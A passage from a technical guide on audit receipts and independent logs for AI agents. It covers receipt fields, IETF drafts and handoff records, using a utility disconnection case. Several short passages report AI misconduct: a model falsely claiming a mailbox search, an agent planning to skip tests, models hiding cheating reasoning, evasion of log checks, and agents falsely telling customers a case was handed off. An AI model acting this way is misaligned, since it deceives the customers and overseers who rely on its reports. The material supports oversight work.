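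The service that receives an agent's call can instead sign a receipt for it. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) describes a protocol in which the service also encrypts the receipt, so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Each receipt takes about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time to create and is just under half a kilobyte. The receipts are small because they contain hashes of the input and output instead of the text. Reviewers could therefore use a receipt from the case system to confirm which handoff note arrived, but they would need a copy of the note to learn whether it mentioned a ventilator.

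An agent that calls no service generates no receipts. The operator of the public log could also return ten valid receipts and withhold ten more without the owner knowing. The biggest obstacle is that services have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

Signed receipts are often less independent than they sound. In Basu's *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs the agent (the harness) signs a receipt for every tool call, using a key that the model cannot access. This exposes a model that claims to have searched a mailbox when it did not. It does not protect against a faulty harness, because the harness holds the key. Most of the seven other receipt schemes that Figuera reviewed also leave the key with the agent or its operator.

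### Comparing two records in both directions

An independent record is of little use until someone compares it with the agent's log. Suppose the firm in the email case does this for one day's emails with attachments:

| Email | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract to the outside lawyer | Contract to the outside lawyer | The records agree |
| 2 | Invoice to the outside lawyer | No entry | The email failed or went by another route, the gateway lost its entry, or the agent's entry is false |
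| 3 | No entry | Report to a press address | The agent sent it without logging it, the log dropped the entry, or someone else used the account |
| 4 | Letter to the outside lawyer | The same letter to a different address | Another system redirected it, the agent logged the wrong address, or someone altered a record |

Checking each entry in the agent's log against the gateway's log tests what auditors call occurrence, or whether the recorded events took place. Checking in the other direction tests completeness, or whether the agent's log leaves anything out. A firm that ran only the first check would find the problems with emails 2 and 4 but miss email 3, which is probably the one it most needs to know about.

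A mismatch is a reason to investigate, not proof of a violation. When two sources disagree, the PCAOB requires auditors to do the work needed to resolve the disagreement and to consider whether it affects the rest of the audit. For email 2, the firm could ask the lawyer whether the invoice arrived. For email 4, both logs may be accurate, because the agent's log records what the agent requested and the gateway's log records where the letter went. Email 1 also needs more work, because agreement about its delivery doesn't show that anyone approved it.

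Hearsay shows that honest records often differ in this kind of comparison. In an earlier test with records that the rules had not been written for, the program flagged 37 of 115 unaltered records when it allowed only for the harmless differences that Dai and colleagues had named beforehand. Most of these false alarms occurred because the harness had never sent a final tool result back to the model. Only one remained after the team extended its list of exceptions, but the team had already seen the records by then. An organisation can avoid this problem by comparing its logs on ordinary days and agreeing on the exceptions before an incident.

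Those exceptions should depend on an entry's type or position, not its wording. The researchers abandoned a draft rule that excused any text containing certain standard messages, because a dishonest harness could have gotten a false entry excused by quoting one of those messages in it.

Entries also need to match one to one. The researchers gave a model their rules and asked it to invent entries that would escape detection. The program caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence, because it checked only whether the sentence appeared somewhere in the ledger. With a small later repair, a stricter version that let each ledger entry account for only one matching entry caught all 50 attempts in a second round. In the email case, the equivalent mistake would be to let one delivery account for two identical entries in the agent's log.

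If a comparison finds no mismatches, the records may be sound or the comparison may be broken. To test the comparison, the researchers ran 199 unaltered records against the ledger from a different task, and the program flagged every one. The firm could run a similar test by comparing Monday's agent log with Tuesday's gateway log, which should produce a long list of mismatches.

### When both records are wrong

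Two records can match and both be wrong if they draw on the same source. Dai and colleagues tested this by adding code that changed a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the harness's record. The ledger's log of model traffic then held the same false result as the harness's record, so comparing their texts would have found nothing wrong. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, which showed the failure. The check caught all 11 runs with a changed result and raised no alarm on 14 normal runs.

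The supplier could run into this without anyone being dishonest. If the agent writes a handoff note that leaves out the ventilator, the case system will store the note as written and the two logs will match. Reviewers would find the omission only by checking the telephone or chat platform, which received the customer's words before the agent did. An independent record is most useful when its writer gets the information directly from the customer at the start of the process or the meter at the end.

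Combining logs can also create a shared fault. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes a single evidence record that links each decision to its enforcement in the network, identity, endpoint and data systems. This record would be convenient to search, but if one component assembles it, an error in that component could affect all of it. The organisation should therefore keep the original logs as well.

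An agent may also bypass the independent writer. For the GPT-5.5 runs, Dai and colleagues blocked every network route except the one through their logging, and no other connection succeeded. Blocking routes can disrupt the agent. In one repeat of the aider test, the software could no longer download its list of model settings, so it fell back to a much lower limit on reply length. Seven runs ended after a single call, and the researchers had to set the limit by hand and start again.

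To close the other routes, the supplier mainly needs to make sure that the agent has no password or key that would let it reach the order system or send email directly. The supplier should also give the agent an account that no employee uses, which would have ruled out one of the three explanations in State E.

None of this helps if one administrator can rewrite both logs. Figuera suggests relying on records from several services, since a genuine action involving them should leave a trace in each, and a false record in one would probably lack support from the others. A disconnection should leave entries in the order system and the meter, so anyone inventing or hiding one would have to change both.

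If the supplier can improve only one log right away, the order system's log is a good choice. Every disconnection order has to pass through that system, including orders in cases that the agent misunderstood or failed to log. That log cannot show whether anyone knew about the ventilator, so the supplier should improve the platform's copy of the customer's conversation next.

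## What each receipt should contain

The order system's log, the conversation platform and the meter will each produce receipts about the same household. Reviewers can join those receipts only if the systems share common fields. The law largely leaves the choice of fields to the organisation. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act requires logging but prescribes no specific fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation.

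### The common fields

| Field | Contents | What reviewers cannot establish without it |
|---|---|---|
| Event identifier | A value unique to this event | Whether two similar entries describe two events or the same one twice |
| Correlation identifier | A value that every system handling the case carries | Whether an entry in the case system and an order in the order system belong to the same case |
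| Parent event | The identifier of the event that led to this one | What prompted the action |
| Sequence number | The writer's running count of its receipts | Whether a receipt is missing from the middle of the log, and which of two events in the same millisecond came first |
| Writer | The system that created the receipt | Whether the receipt is independent of the agent and its team |
| Agent and model versions | The exact releases in use | Which software made the decision, and which other cases it handled |
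| Prompt and tool versions | The standing instructions and the tool definitions in use | What the agent's instructions were, and what the tool would have done with its request |
| Policy version and result | The rules in force, and the result of any automatic check | Whether the action complied with the rules of that day |
| Exact arguments | The details passed to the tool | Which household an order was for, and when it was due to run |
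| Approver | The person who authorised the action, and a reference to the approval | Whether someone with the power to approve the action did so |
| Outcome | The receiving system's reply | Whether the request had any effect |
| Time and clock source | When the event happened, and which clock supplied the time | Whether a stop came before or after a disconnection |

Some fields will not apply to every writer. A meter, for instance, has no prompt, so it should write "not applicable" in that field instead of leaving it blank.

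### Formats on offer

No standard format exists yet. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, describe a research prototype that covers most of the table. It records eight things about each action:

- intent: the tool and arguments that the model proposed
- policy evaluation: which checks ran, their verdicts and the policy version
- human approval: who approved, when, and what the approver saw
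- execution: the command or call that actually ran, with its exact parameters
- effects: the reply, the change or the error
- context provenance: the sources and earlier tool outputs that the agent used, and whether it was running in a test or a live system
- code provenance: hashes of the agent's software, tools and add-on packages
- delegation provenance: which agent asked for the action, and with what authority.

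Separate fields make a log much easier to search. In a test on synthetic incidents, a structured query for policy checks returned only relevant events, while about one in 77 results from a plain text search was relevant.

Most of the other proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. These drafts are not binding and expire within six months. The IETF says they should be cited only as work in progress.

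Four of them come from individuals. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), now in a second version dated 19 August, sets out twelve mandatory fields and a longer list of optional ones. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026), which had reached a fourth version by August, focuses on decisions to allow or refuse a tool call. *Signed, Hash-Chained Action Receipts for AI Agents* (Sahu, 2026) proposes a small receipt that anyone can check offline, and names seven other drafts on signed or chained records, including Farley's and Sharif's. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) divides records into interactions with users, actions, delegations and changes in authorisation. Its second version, dated 7 September, describes its field names as placeholders.

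A fifth text has more backing. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which deals with how software identifies itself across systems, has adopted a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, and it continues as draft-ietf-wimse-aims. This means that a group has agreed to develop it, but it too binds nobody. The July 2026 version, the last under the old name, requires audit events to record at least:

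- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acts for, if there is one
- the tool or resource
- the action requested and the authorisation decision
- the time and a correlation identifier
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause.

The minimum fields omit the arguments and the outcome. If the supplier recorded only these fields, the entry for a disconnection order would show that the arrears agent asked the order system to create an order and got permission, and it would look much the same for every household. The correlation identifier might lead reviewers to the account number in another system, but only if that system kept the arguments. The same IETF text also requires deployments to keep enough information to reconstruct the agent's behaviour afterwards, so an organisation that records only the minimum fields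 could fail this broader requirement.

*WIMSE Authorization Evidence* (2026), an individual draft, notes that whoever builds the system chooses the record's format. It proposes a signed record for the authorisation decision.

| Format | Tool arguments | Policy | Approver | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Proposed and executed, in encrypted storage | Version and verdict | Identity, time and what the approver saw | Reply, change or error |
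| Sharif | Hash only | Optional reference | Only if a person intervened | One of five values, such as "denied" |
| Farley | Banned; optional hash | Optional hash | No field for a named person | The decision, with the result in a later receipt |
| Sahu | Required, but preferably as hashes or identifiers | No separate field | Optional user name | Success or failure |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz (sample action record) | None | Scope of the permission | In a separate record | None |
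| Kasselman and colleagues (July minimum) | None | Authorisation decision | None, only the user the agent acts for | None |

None of the six has a separate field for the prompt version. Sharif comes closest, recommending a hash of the agent's configuration at the start of each session. Recording the prompt version hardly seems optional, given the line about brevity that was in the prompt of Anthropic's coding agent for four days.

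The supplier could start with the Flight Recorder's eight groups and add the model version, prompt version and clock source. It should also put a schema version in every receipt, because the formats are still changing. Sharif's first version did not require recording whether an entry came before or after the action, and Farley has since changed how to compute the policy hash.

Many organisations already collect traces with OpenTelemetry, a widely used set of open-source monitoring tools. The supplier can probably reuse the trace identifier as its correlation identifier. However, Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that existing methods of passing identifiers between systems need extending to cover identity, delegation and authorisation. The supplier should also check a few real traces to see whether its setup stores complete tool arguments.

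### Fields that can mislead

**Parent event.** Sequence numbers already give the order of events, so the parent field is more useful for recording an event's cause. Sharif's parent field holds the identifier of the previous record, while Kühlewind and Birkholz's points to the user request that motivated the action. Suppose a customer mentions a ventilator and then asks about a bill, and the agent looks up the bill before it starts a handoff. By Sharif's definition, the bill lookup would be the handoff's parent, even if the ventilator comment prompted the handoff. The harness can log which model call produced a tool call. Any claim about which of the customer's sentences led the model to make that tool call is an inference and does not belong in this field.

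**Arguments.** The Flight Recorder stores the proposed arguments separately from the executed ones because software between the model and the tool can change them. If the agent asked for a 30-day hold on a disconnection and the tool capped it at 12 hours, the proposed arguments alone would suggest the household was safe.

**Policy.** A version number doesn't reliably identify a policy if someone can edit the text without changing the number. Farley therefore hashes each policy file and has the organisation publish the files so that outsiders can recompute the hashes. The receipt should also include the information the check used. An automatic check of H-2 that looked only at a medical flag on the account would return "does not apply" for a household whose ventilator was mentioned in conversation but not recorded on the account.

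**Approver.** The writer of a receipt can put any name in this field, so Farley's rule for supporting evidence is worth adopting. Under that rule, a named authority counts as independent confirmation only if it signed the statement with its own key, reviewers got that key from somewhere other than the receipt, and the receipt's writer does not control it. A reference to the authorisation server's own log is a simpler alternative. Kasselman and colleagues do not accept a click in the agent's interface as sufficient authorisation, and neither does the firm's policy P-7. Sharif recommends recording a pseudonym or role instead of the person's name, which requires the organisation to keep a list of who held each one and when.

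**Outcome.** In Sharif's format, an entry written before an action can have the outcome "success", which means only that the software allowed the action to proceed. Anyone who counted successes without checking the phase (whether each entry was written before or after the action) would overestimate how many actions took place. For high-risk systems, Sharif requires an entry before any action that changes something outside the agent, and expects another afterwards. The earlier entry shows that a check came before the action, which an entry written afterwards cannot prove.

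The receipt should record the receiving system's reply as the outcome, not the agent's interpretation of it. Sahu's true-or-false field is too coarse because an order that timed out may still have run, and one that the order system accepted may not have run yet.

**Time.** A timestamp only records what the writer's clock showed, and Sahu warns against relying on it if an adversary controls the machine. Ordinary clock errors matter too. If one system's clock is two minutes slow, a stop logged at 09:14 happened at 09:16, after the electricity went off. Sharif recommends synchronising clocks, monitoring them for drift and comparing timestamps with those from other systems. None of the drafts requires receipts to name the clock source or its likely error, so the supplier would have to add both.

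### Storing the content or only a hash

Most of these formats keep what people and agents wrote out of the receipt. Sahu explains that organisations keep receipts for years and send them to outsiders, so anything in them spreads further and lasts longer than it would in an ordinary log. Sharif and Farley ban raw prompts and tool arguments, although Farley also allows a preview of up to 256 characters of the associated data, which could include prompt or argument text.

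As with Figuera's signed receipts, reviewers can use a hash to check a text they already have, but they can't recover the text from the hash. If someone produces a handoff note whose hash doesn't match, reviewers still don't know whether the difference is a comma or the sentence about the ventilator.

Hashing does not always protect privacy. When there are few possible values, anyone can hash each of them and look for a match, which contradicts Sharif's statement that nobody can recover the original content from its hash. Guessing a yes-or-no medical flag takes at most two attempts. Farley's optional method adds a salt, a random value mixed in before hashing, so that guessing fails unless someone also has the salt.

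The supplier could divide its data like this:

- Short values that determine an effect, such as the account, the type of order and its time, go in the receipt as they are.
- Conversations, notes and other free text go in a separate encrypted store. The receipt holds their hash and location, and the supplier keeps both for equally long.
- For documents that another system already keeps, the receipt needs only a version and a hash, as long as that system keeps old versions.
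- Passwords and access tokens never go in. An identifier for the token is enough.

Putting account numbers in receipts departs from Sharif's and Farley's rules and requires the supplier to restrict who can read the receipts. The alternative is to put the arguments in the encrypted store as well, as the Flight Recorder does. The Flight Recorder encrypts each event with a separate key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand can get only those three keys. That limit depends on cooperation, because a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could open every event in it.

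Sharif also permits, but does not require, a separate store for raw data, linked by the record identifier. The supplier should treat this store as compulsory for any decision that could end in a disconnection.

### The dispute over written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Ezell and colleagues want investigators to have access to it. They cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's reasoning showed its plan to cheat by skipping tests. They also expect it to help explain how a prompt injection (a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads) succeeded. Pustozerova and colleagues ask for any available trace of the run and observe that harmless-looking prompts and data can develop into an attack during reasoning. The Singapore Consensus principle also lists reasoning traces among the things to log.

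Bindschaedler and colleagues leave reasoning text out of the receipt. They argue that it varies between providers and model versions and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and that the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it.

The varying form of reasoning text is a good reason not to build a policy check on it, but reviewers can still read it. Privacy concerns apply equally to conversations, which the supplier has to keep anyway. A contractual ban on keeping reasoning text is a more serious obstacle, and some models do not expose their reasoning, so the supplier should find out what it can keep before it chooses a vendor.

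If the agent in the disconnection case had written in its reasoning, "Customer's husband depends on a ventilator, so H-2 applies and I should transfer the case," this would be good evidence that the detail had reached the model, which is unlikely to have invented it. It would not show that the agent called the handoff tool or that an employee accepted the case. If the reasoning didn't mention a ventilator, the model might still have had the information, and only a copy of its context could show whether it did.

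If a model's reasoning states a plan to break a rule, reviewers can look for evidence of it in the other records. Reasoning that looks innocent is weaker evidence and rules out very little, because models may hide such plans. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about cheating led them to hide it.

The disconnection claims don't rely on the agent's own records, so a receipt doesn't need to include the agent's reasoning. If the supplier is allowed to keep the reasoning, the best place for it is the encrypted store, with a label identifying it as the agent's own statement. Sharif's optional hash of the reasoning is useful only if someone has kept the text.

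### An example receipt

Suppose that on 2 March 2026 the supplier's agent ordered a disconnection for a different household, which was in arrears and had no known medical need. The gateway between the agent and the order system wrote this receipt. The hashes are shortened.

```json
{
  "schema": "receipt-1.2",
  "event_id": "evt-58213",
  "correlation_id": "case-20417",
  "sequence": 90412,
  "writer": "order-gateway",
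  "phase": "after",
  "before_event": "evt-58212",
  "reported_by_harness": {
    "parent_event": "model-call-3391",
    "agent": "arrears-agent 3.8.1",
    "model": "vendor-model 2026-01-15",
    "prompt": "arrears-27, sha256:61c0...9ab4",
    "proposed_arguments": {"account": "A-7719", "run_at": "2026-03-05T00:00:00Z"}
  },
  "tool": "create_disconnection_order 2.4",
  "sent_arguments": {"account": "A-7719", "run_at": "2026-03-05T09:00:00Z"},
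  "policy": {
    "id": "H-2", "version": 4, "hash": "sha256:d27e...10f3",
    "input": {"medical_flag": "none"},
    "result": "does_not_apply"
  },
  "approver": {"id": "staff-114", "approval": "grant-6630"},
  "outcome": {"status": "queued", "order": "ord-4471"},
  "conversation": {"hash": "sha256:8be5...c742", "store": "chat-archive"},
  "time": {"event": "2026-03-02T10:41:37.204Z", "clock": "site time server", "max_error_ms": 40}
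}
```

`schema` gives the format version, and `event_id` identifies this event. `correlation_id` is the case number that the other systems also use. `sequence` is the gateway's running count, so if reviewers have receipts 90411 and 90413 but not this one, they know one is missing. `writer` names the gateway. `phase` shows that the gateway wrote this receipt after sending the order, and `before_event` points to the receipt it wrote before sending.

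The gateway has no access to the agent's internals, so `reported_by_harness` separates data supplied by the harness from data the gateway observed directly. `parent_event` is the model call that produced the request. `agent`, `model` and `prompt` identify the versions in use, and reviewers can use the hash to check that an archived copy of the prompt is the right one. `proposed_arguments` holds the account and time the model selected.

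`tool` gives the tool and its version. `sent_arguments` is what the order system received, including the time of 09:00. The agent had proposed midnight, but the gateway changed it because the supplier disconnects only during working hours.

The `policy` field identifies the text of H-2 and gives the result of the check. Its `input` line is the one to read most carefully, because it shows that the check used only the flag on the account. A household with a ventilator that nobody had added to the account would get the same result as a household without one. Reviewers can follow `conversation` to the archived chat and use the hash to confirm that the text has not changed.

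`approver` gives a staff pseudonym and the number of the grant in the authorisation server's log, where reviewers can check who approved the order and what it covered. `time` includes which clock was used and its maximum error, here 40 milliseconds. That error would matter if a stop arrived at almost the same moment.

The `outcome` field shows that the order system accepted the order and put it in a queue. At that point the household still had electricity. To find out whether the order ran three days later, reviewers would need receipts with the same correlation identifier from the order system and the meter.

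## Recording whether a handoff fired

A handoff can sit in a queue, as that disconnection order did, so "the handoff fired" may mean only that the agent queued it. The supplier should record six events separately.

| Event | In an H-2 case | Best writer | What can go wrong before the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present | The customer mentions a ventilator | Telephone or chat platform | The rule never runs on that message |
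| Rule evaluated | A check decides whether H-2 applies | The software that runs the check | The check gives the wrong answer, or nothing acts on the right one |
| Handoff issued | The agent asks for a ticket | Gateway, or the harness if there is no gateway | The request gets lost, times out or goes to the wrong queue |
| Handoff delivered | A ticket exists | Case system | Nobody opens the ticket, or someone closes it unread as a duplicate |
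| Handoff accepted | An employee takes the case | Case system | The employee does nothing, or works on the wrong account |
| Handoff acted upon | The employee orders a stop | The system that receives the order | The stop fails |

Reviewers can start from the last recorded event and work backwards. An employee can accept only a ticket that exists, so a recorded acceptance shows that there was a ticket even if its delivery entry is lost. It doesn't show that the handoff rule worked, because the customer may have phoned again and reached someone who opened the ticket by hand.

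### The recorder in automated cars

Cars with automated lane keeping already record handoffs from a machine to a person. The system steers, accelerates and brakes by itself for long periods on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. It issues a transition demand, a signal for the driver to take over, before a motorway exit or when the lane markings disappear.

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires each of these cars to carry a recorder that allows investigators to determine how the system and the driver interacted. The regulation first came into force in January 2021, and the United Nations lists 57 parties to it. Three of the events that the recorder must store cover most of a handoff:

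- a transition demand, with one of eight reasons, such as a planned event, a system failure or an unavailable driver
- deactivation of the system, with the driver action that caused it, such as overriding the steering
- a minimum risk manoeuvre, which the car performs if the driver does not take over.

Each entry includes the date and the time to the second, accurate to within one second. Investigators must be able to identify the software version in use at the time. If several entries share a timestamp, the data must show their order. The order matters because a car at 130 km/h covers about 36 metres in a second.

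The minimum risk manoeuvre is the part most worth copying. A severe fault can also trigger one, but if the manoeuvre follows a transition demand with no deactivation in between, that sequence is positive evidence that the driver did not take over. In an ordinary ticket queue, the only sign that nobody responded may be a missing entry. The supplier could set a time limit on H-2 tickets and have the case system log "not accepted in time" when the limit expires.

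The required data do not include the car's speed, what its sensors detected, who was driving or which warnings the driver saw. A separate crash recorder may hold some of this. Notes from a UN working party, posted on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that follows vehicle regulation, help explain why so little is required. The working party agreed that the recorder's main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, though others could use the data to settle liability.

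The recorder also doesn't have to store decisions that no handoff was needed. Suppose a car drives into heavy rain, issues no transition demand and crashes. The data would show that the system was active and made no demand, but not whether it had detected the rain and judged it safe to continue.

GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes newer UN recommendations that would partly fill this gap. They add an entry for when the car leaves the conditions its system was designed for, as well as sensor and vehicle data around events such as collisions. By 2026 the UN group had moved its guidance into a planned regulation on automated driving, according to GlobalAutoRegs, and Sweden had asked whether Regulation No. 157 would be changed to match.

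### Proving that a handoff did not fire

If the case system's log is complete and contains no acceptance, it contradicts the claim that the case was handed off, but reviewers can't tell from it why nobody accepted the case. To find out, they have to start with the handoff rule's records, which many programmers would have the system write only when the rule fires.

The supplier should log every evaluation, including those that don't trigger a handoff. Suppose a customer says that her husband uses a breathing machine at night, and a classifier scores the remark 0.71 for medical dependence, below the handoff threshold of 0.80. Besides the common fields, the entry should contain the message identifier, a reference to the exact text the classifier received, the score and the threshold. Reviewers could then see that the software worked as designed and that the threshold was too high for this case.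 If the text was a summary that left out the breathing machine, they would look for the fault in the summary instead.

With only "H-2: false" on record, reviewers could not tell these two failures apart.

An evaluation can also be missing altogether. Nian and colleagues' metric measures how many phases of a run a log covers, but it cannot distinguish a phase that never occurred from one that occurred but was not recorded. They suggest that explicit markers at the start and end of each phase may be needed, and leave the measurement as an open problem.

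Markers work better alongside sequence numbers and heartbeats. A heartbeat is an entry that the software writes at fixed intervals, say every minute, even if nothing has happened. It should include the latest sequence number, because otherwise nobody would notice if the last few entries before a crash were missing.

| What the rule's log contains for a message | What reviewers can conclude |
|---|---|
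| Start marker, and end marker with the result "false" | The rule ran and did not call for a handoff |
| Start marker only, with no entries missing | The check began but did not finish normally |
| No markers, with regular heartbeats and no missing numbers | The logging was working, but no check reported that it had started |
| No markers, with heartbeats or numbers missing | Undecidable from this log |

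If the software never starts a check, it doesn't use up a sequence number, so the log shows no gap. The supplier needs a separate count to detect these missed checks. If the chat platform recorded 9,300 customer messages in a day and the rule's log covers 9,298, two messages went unchecked, and reviewers can use the identifiers to find them.

Logging every "no" produces many more entries than logging only handoffs, but it need not cause a problematic delay. Nian and colleagues describe Aegis, a program that checks each tool call before it runs and records the decision as allow, block or pending. In a test of 1,000 calls, the checks added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. A model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. The "pending" state is also useful for handoffs, because a case waiting for a person has neither succeeded nor failed.

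### What agent frameworks record by default

When one agent hands a case to another, the receiving agent can start work immediately. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* describes such a handoff as control moving to a specialist agent. A person may take hours to accept a case, or never accept it, and the acceptance happens in a system that may not be connected to the agent framework. Default records suit handoffs between agents much better than handoffs to people.

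In OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, each handoff is a tool that the model can call. OpenAI's *Handoffs* gives the example of a refund agent, which the model reaches through a tool named `transfer_to_refund_agent`. If the model doesn't call the tool, the reply contains no handoff and there is no rule evaluation to log. The supplier should therefore run the H-2 check as separate software on every message instead of leaving the decision to the model.

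The SDK offers such checks, called guardrails. According to OpenAI's *Tracing module*, the trace entry for a guardrail holds its name and whether it triggered. The entry therefore records a negative result, but not the input or the threshold. The value also defaults to "false", so a check that crashed could look like one that found nothing unless the trace also recorded the error.

The SDK's entry for a handoff has two data fields of its own, which name the agent that handed over and the agent that received. One of OpenAI's examples is a handoff to an "Escalation agent". If the supplier's agent handed the ventilator case to such an agent, the trace would show an escalation even if no employee ever heard about it. A reason for the handoff appears only if the developer requires the model to give one and writes code to log it.

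Developers can add more. The SDK notifies their code when each step starts and ends, so the code that receives these notifications is a convenient place to write the start and end markers.

OpenAI also runs agents on its own servers and traces them by default. OpenAI's *Tracing* shows an example trace in which a main agent made two tool calls, each starting a subagent. The trace has a separate entry for each subagent with its duration and outcome. This is much better evidence of delivery between agents than a pair of names. But the service builds a trace only after a turn (one cycle of the agent's work) has ended, and an organisation can download traces only if it has export enabled. Each download contains only the traces ready at that moment, so the supplier would need to keep collecting them.

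Agents from different companies can pass work to each other through Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol that Google launched in 2025. Version 1.0 was finalized in March 2026. The receiving agent normally creates a task, and the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines task states that match several of the six events. "Submitted" means the receiver has acknowledged the task, "working" means it is processing the task, and "rejected" means it has decided not to do the task.

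These states would make a good handoff record, but the protocol doesn't require agents to keep them. A task holds only its current status, and the timestamp is optional. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* likewise describes looking up a task as returning its latest state. A reviewer who looks up a completed task may therefore not learn when the receiver accepted it. The task's history contains messages rather than state changes, and the receiving agent decides which messages to keep. Some connectors return even less. Workato's *A2A Protocol* documentation shows that the connector's status query omits the message history unless the user selects it.

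A "task not found" response does not prove that a handoff never arrived. An agent may answer a simple request with a message and never create a task (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*). The default task store in the software kits is in memory, so a restart can erase the task (Ghumare, second part of the guide). The specification also tells servers not to distinguish a task that does not exist from one that the caller has no permission to see.

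The table summarises the defaults.

| System | Evidence that the agent issued a handoff | Evidence that the receiver took it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Agents SDK | The names of the two agents | The receiving agent's own entries in the trace | No reason, and no sign of whether a person was involved |
| OpenAI's hosted agents | The tool call that started the subagent | The subagent's entry, with its duration and outcome | No trace until the turn ends |
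| A2A version 1.0 | The sender's log, if it keeps one | The task's current state | Earlier states and their times |

An organisation that sends work over A2A can fill the gap by subscribing to status updates and storing each one with its own timestamp. The protocol requires updates to arrive in the order the receiver generated them. A sender that disconnects and reconnects can still miss some, so it should log its connections too.

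A2A can also show that a task is waiting for a person. An agent that needs a credential or human approval can move the task to a state called "authorisation required" and attach an explanation. If another agent delegated the work, it can pass the request up the chain. The status has no field for the person who responds, so the supplier would still need the case system's record of who accepted the ticket.

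When a case passes through several agents, it can get lost at any handoff. Ghumare notes that developers complain about tracing requests across systems because each layer keeps its own records. SC Media, a security trade publication, suggests picking any credential an agent is using and testing whether the system can produce the full chain of delegation, back to a person, within two minutes.

### Retries, duplicates and tickets that don't exist

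Suppose the supplier's agent requests a ticket and gets no reply within ten seconds. The request may never have arrived, the case system may have created the ticket but the reply was lost, or the system may still be processing the request. The harness should log the outcome as "unknown", because "failed" would be a guess. It should then check whether the case system has a ticket for that case and log the result as a new event, leaving the earlier entry unchanged.

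Timeouts are especially likely when a person has to do something. By default, an A2A request waits until the task finishes or needs further input, which Ghumare considers the most likely cause when developers complain that their calls time out. If a request waited an hour and a half for an employee, its connection would probably time out before the employee responded. The sender can instead ask for an immediate reply and follow the task through status updates, but an A2A server may stop trying to deliver these after repeated failures. The default server in AG2, another agent framework, has push notifications turned off, according to AG2's *tasks and push* documentation.

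If the agent tries again after a timeout, it may create a second ticket for the same household. One employee could then close the first ticket as a duplicate of the second while a colleague closes the second as a duplicate of the first. The household would have no open ticket, even though each entry would look reasonable by itself.

Every attempt at a handoff should carry the same handoff identifier and its own attempt number. The case system can then return the existing ticket for a repeat attempt, and reviewers can count one handoff with two attempts. A2A gives each message an identifier but doesn't require the receiver to use it to detect duplicates. The protocol also allows status notifications to arrive twice, so two "working" notices don't mean that two agents took the case. When an employee closes a ticket as a duplicate, the case system should require the number of the ticket that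 remains open.

The agent may also tell a customer "I've passed this to our medical team" when no ticket exists. The model may never have called the handoff tool, or it may have called it in a reply that the harness discarded, as SWE-agent did in the Hearsay tests. Either way, the chat platform's record shows only what the customer was told. If the case system's log is complete and contains no ticket, the case was never delivered.

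This failure deserves a regular check because it leaves the customer with no reason to call again. The supplier could search each day's conversations for such promises and look for a matching ticket for each one. It could also prevent most of these failures by having software outside the model send the confirmation only after the case system returns a ticket number.

### The handoff on 3 March

In the disconnection case, the records contain a complete sequence up to acceptance.

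| Time | Event | Writer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:02:07 | The customer says that someone at home depends on a powered ventilator | Conversation platform |
| 14:02:09 | The H-2 rule returns "true" | Harness |
| 14:02:10 | The agent issues the handoff | Harness |
| 14:02:12 | The ticketing part of the case system creates a ticket | Case system |
| 15:40:31 | An employee accepts the ticket | Case system |

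These records support the claim that the agent transferred the case to an employee, who accepted it before 09:15 the next day. If the ticket names the agent's own account as its creator, reviewers could reach the same verdict without the harness's two entries. Those entries also show that the rule matched the case within two seconds of the customer's statement, so reviewers have no reason to look for a fault in the rule or its threshold.

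The handoff was accepted 5,901 seconds (1 hour, 38 minutes and 21 seconds) after it was issued. The ticket was created within the first two seconds, so the delay was in the staff queue, not the software. Those two seconds are measured using two different clocks, so a small clock error could make the ticket appear to come before the handoff was issued, but it would not matter for the longer wait.

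The claim's only deadline was 09:15, so the wait does not contradict it. The employee accepted the ticket with more than seventeen and a half hours left. If the supplier had scheduled the disconnection for three o'clock that afternoon, the agent would have acted the same way and the handoff would have come too late. That is a good reason to give H-2 tickets a time limit, whatever else the review finds.

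Reviewers should still check what "accepted" means in the case system. Some systems assign a ticket to whoever is next on the rota and mark it as accepted, even if that person has gone home. The entry at 15:40:31 counts as acceptance by a person only if an employee had signed in and took the ticket. The case system should record automatic assignment as a separate event. This sequence does not show what was on the employee's screen at that moment, or whether the employee then tried to stop the disconnection.

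## Recording who received what context

The supplier can show that an employee accepted the ventilator case at 15:40:31 on 3 March, but not yet what information that employee had at the time. A manager who tells the review that "the team had the information" may mean that it was in an archive, that the agent sent it, or that somebody had it on screen. Reviewers need to distinguish five states, because a recipient can reach one without reaching the next.

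| State | Meaning | Record that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Available | The recipient could have looked the information up | The archive's version history, and its access permissions at the time |
| Sent | The sender put the information in a message | A copy of the exact message, from the gateway that passed it on |
| Delivered | The recipient's system accepted the message | That system's receipt, with a hash of what arrived |
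| Displayed or opened | The information was on the person's screen or in the model's input | A context snapshot, plus an access log for anything that needed a click |
| Understood | The recipient grasped what the information meant for the decision | None |

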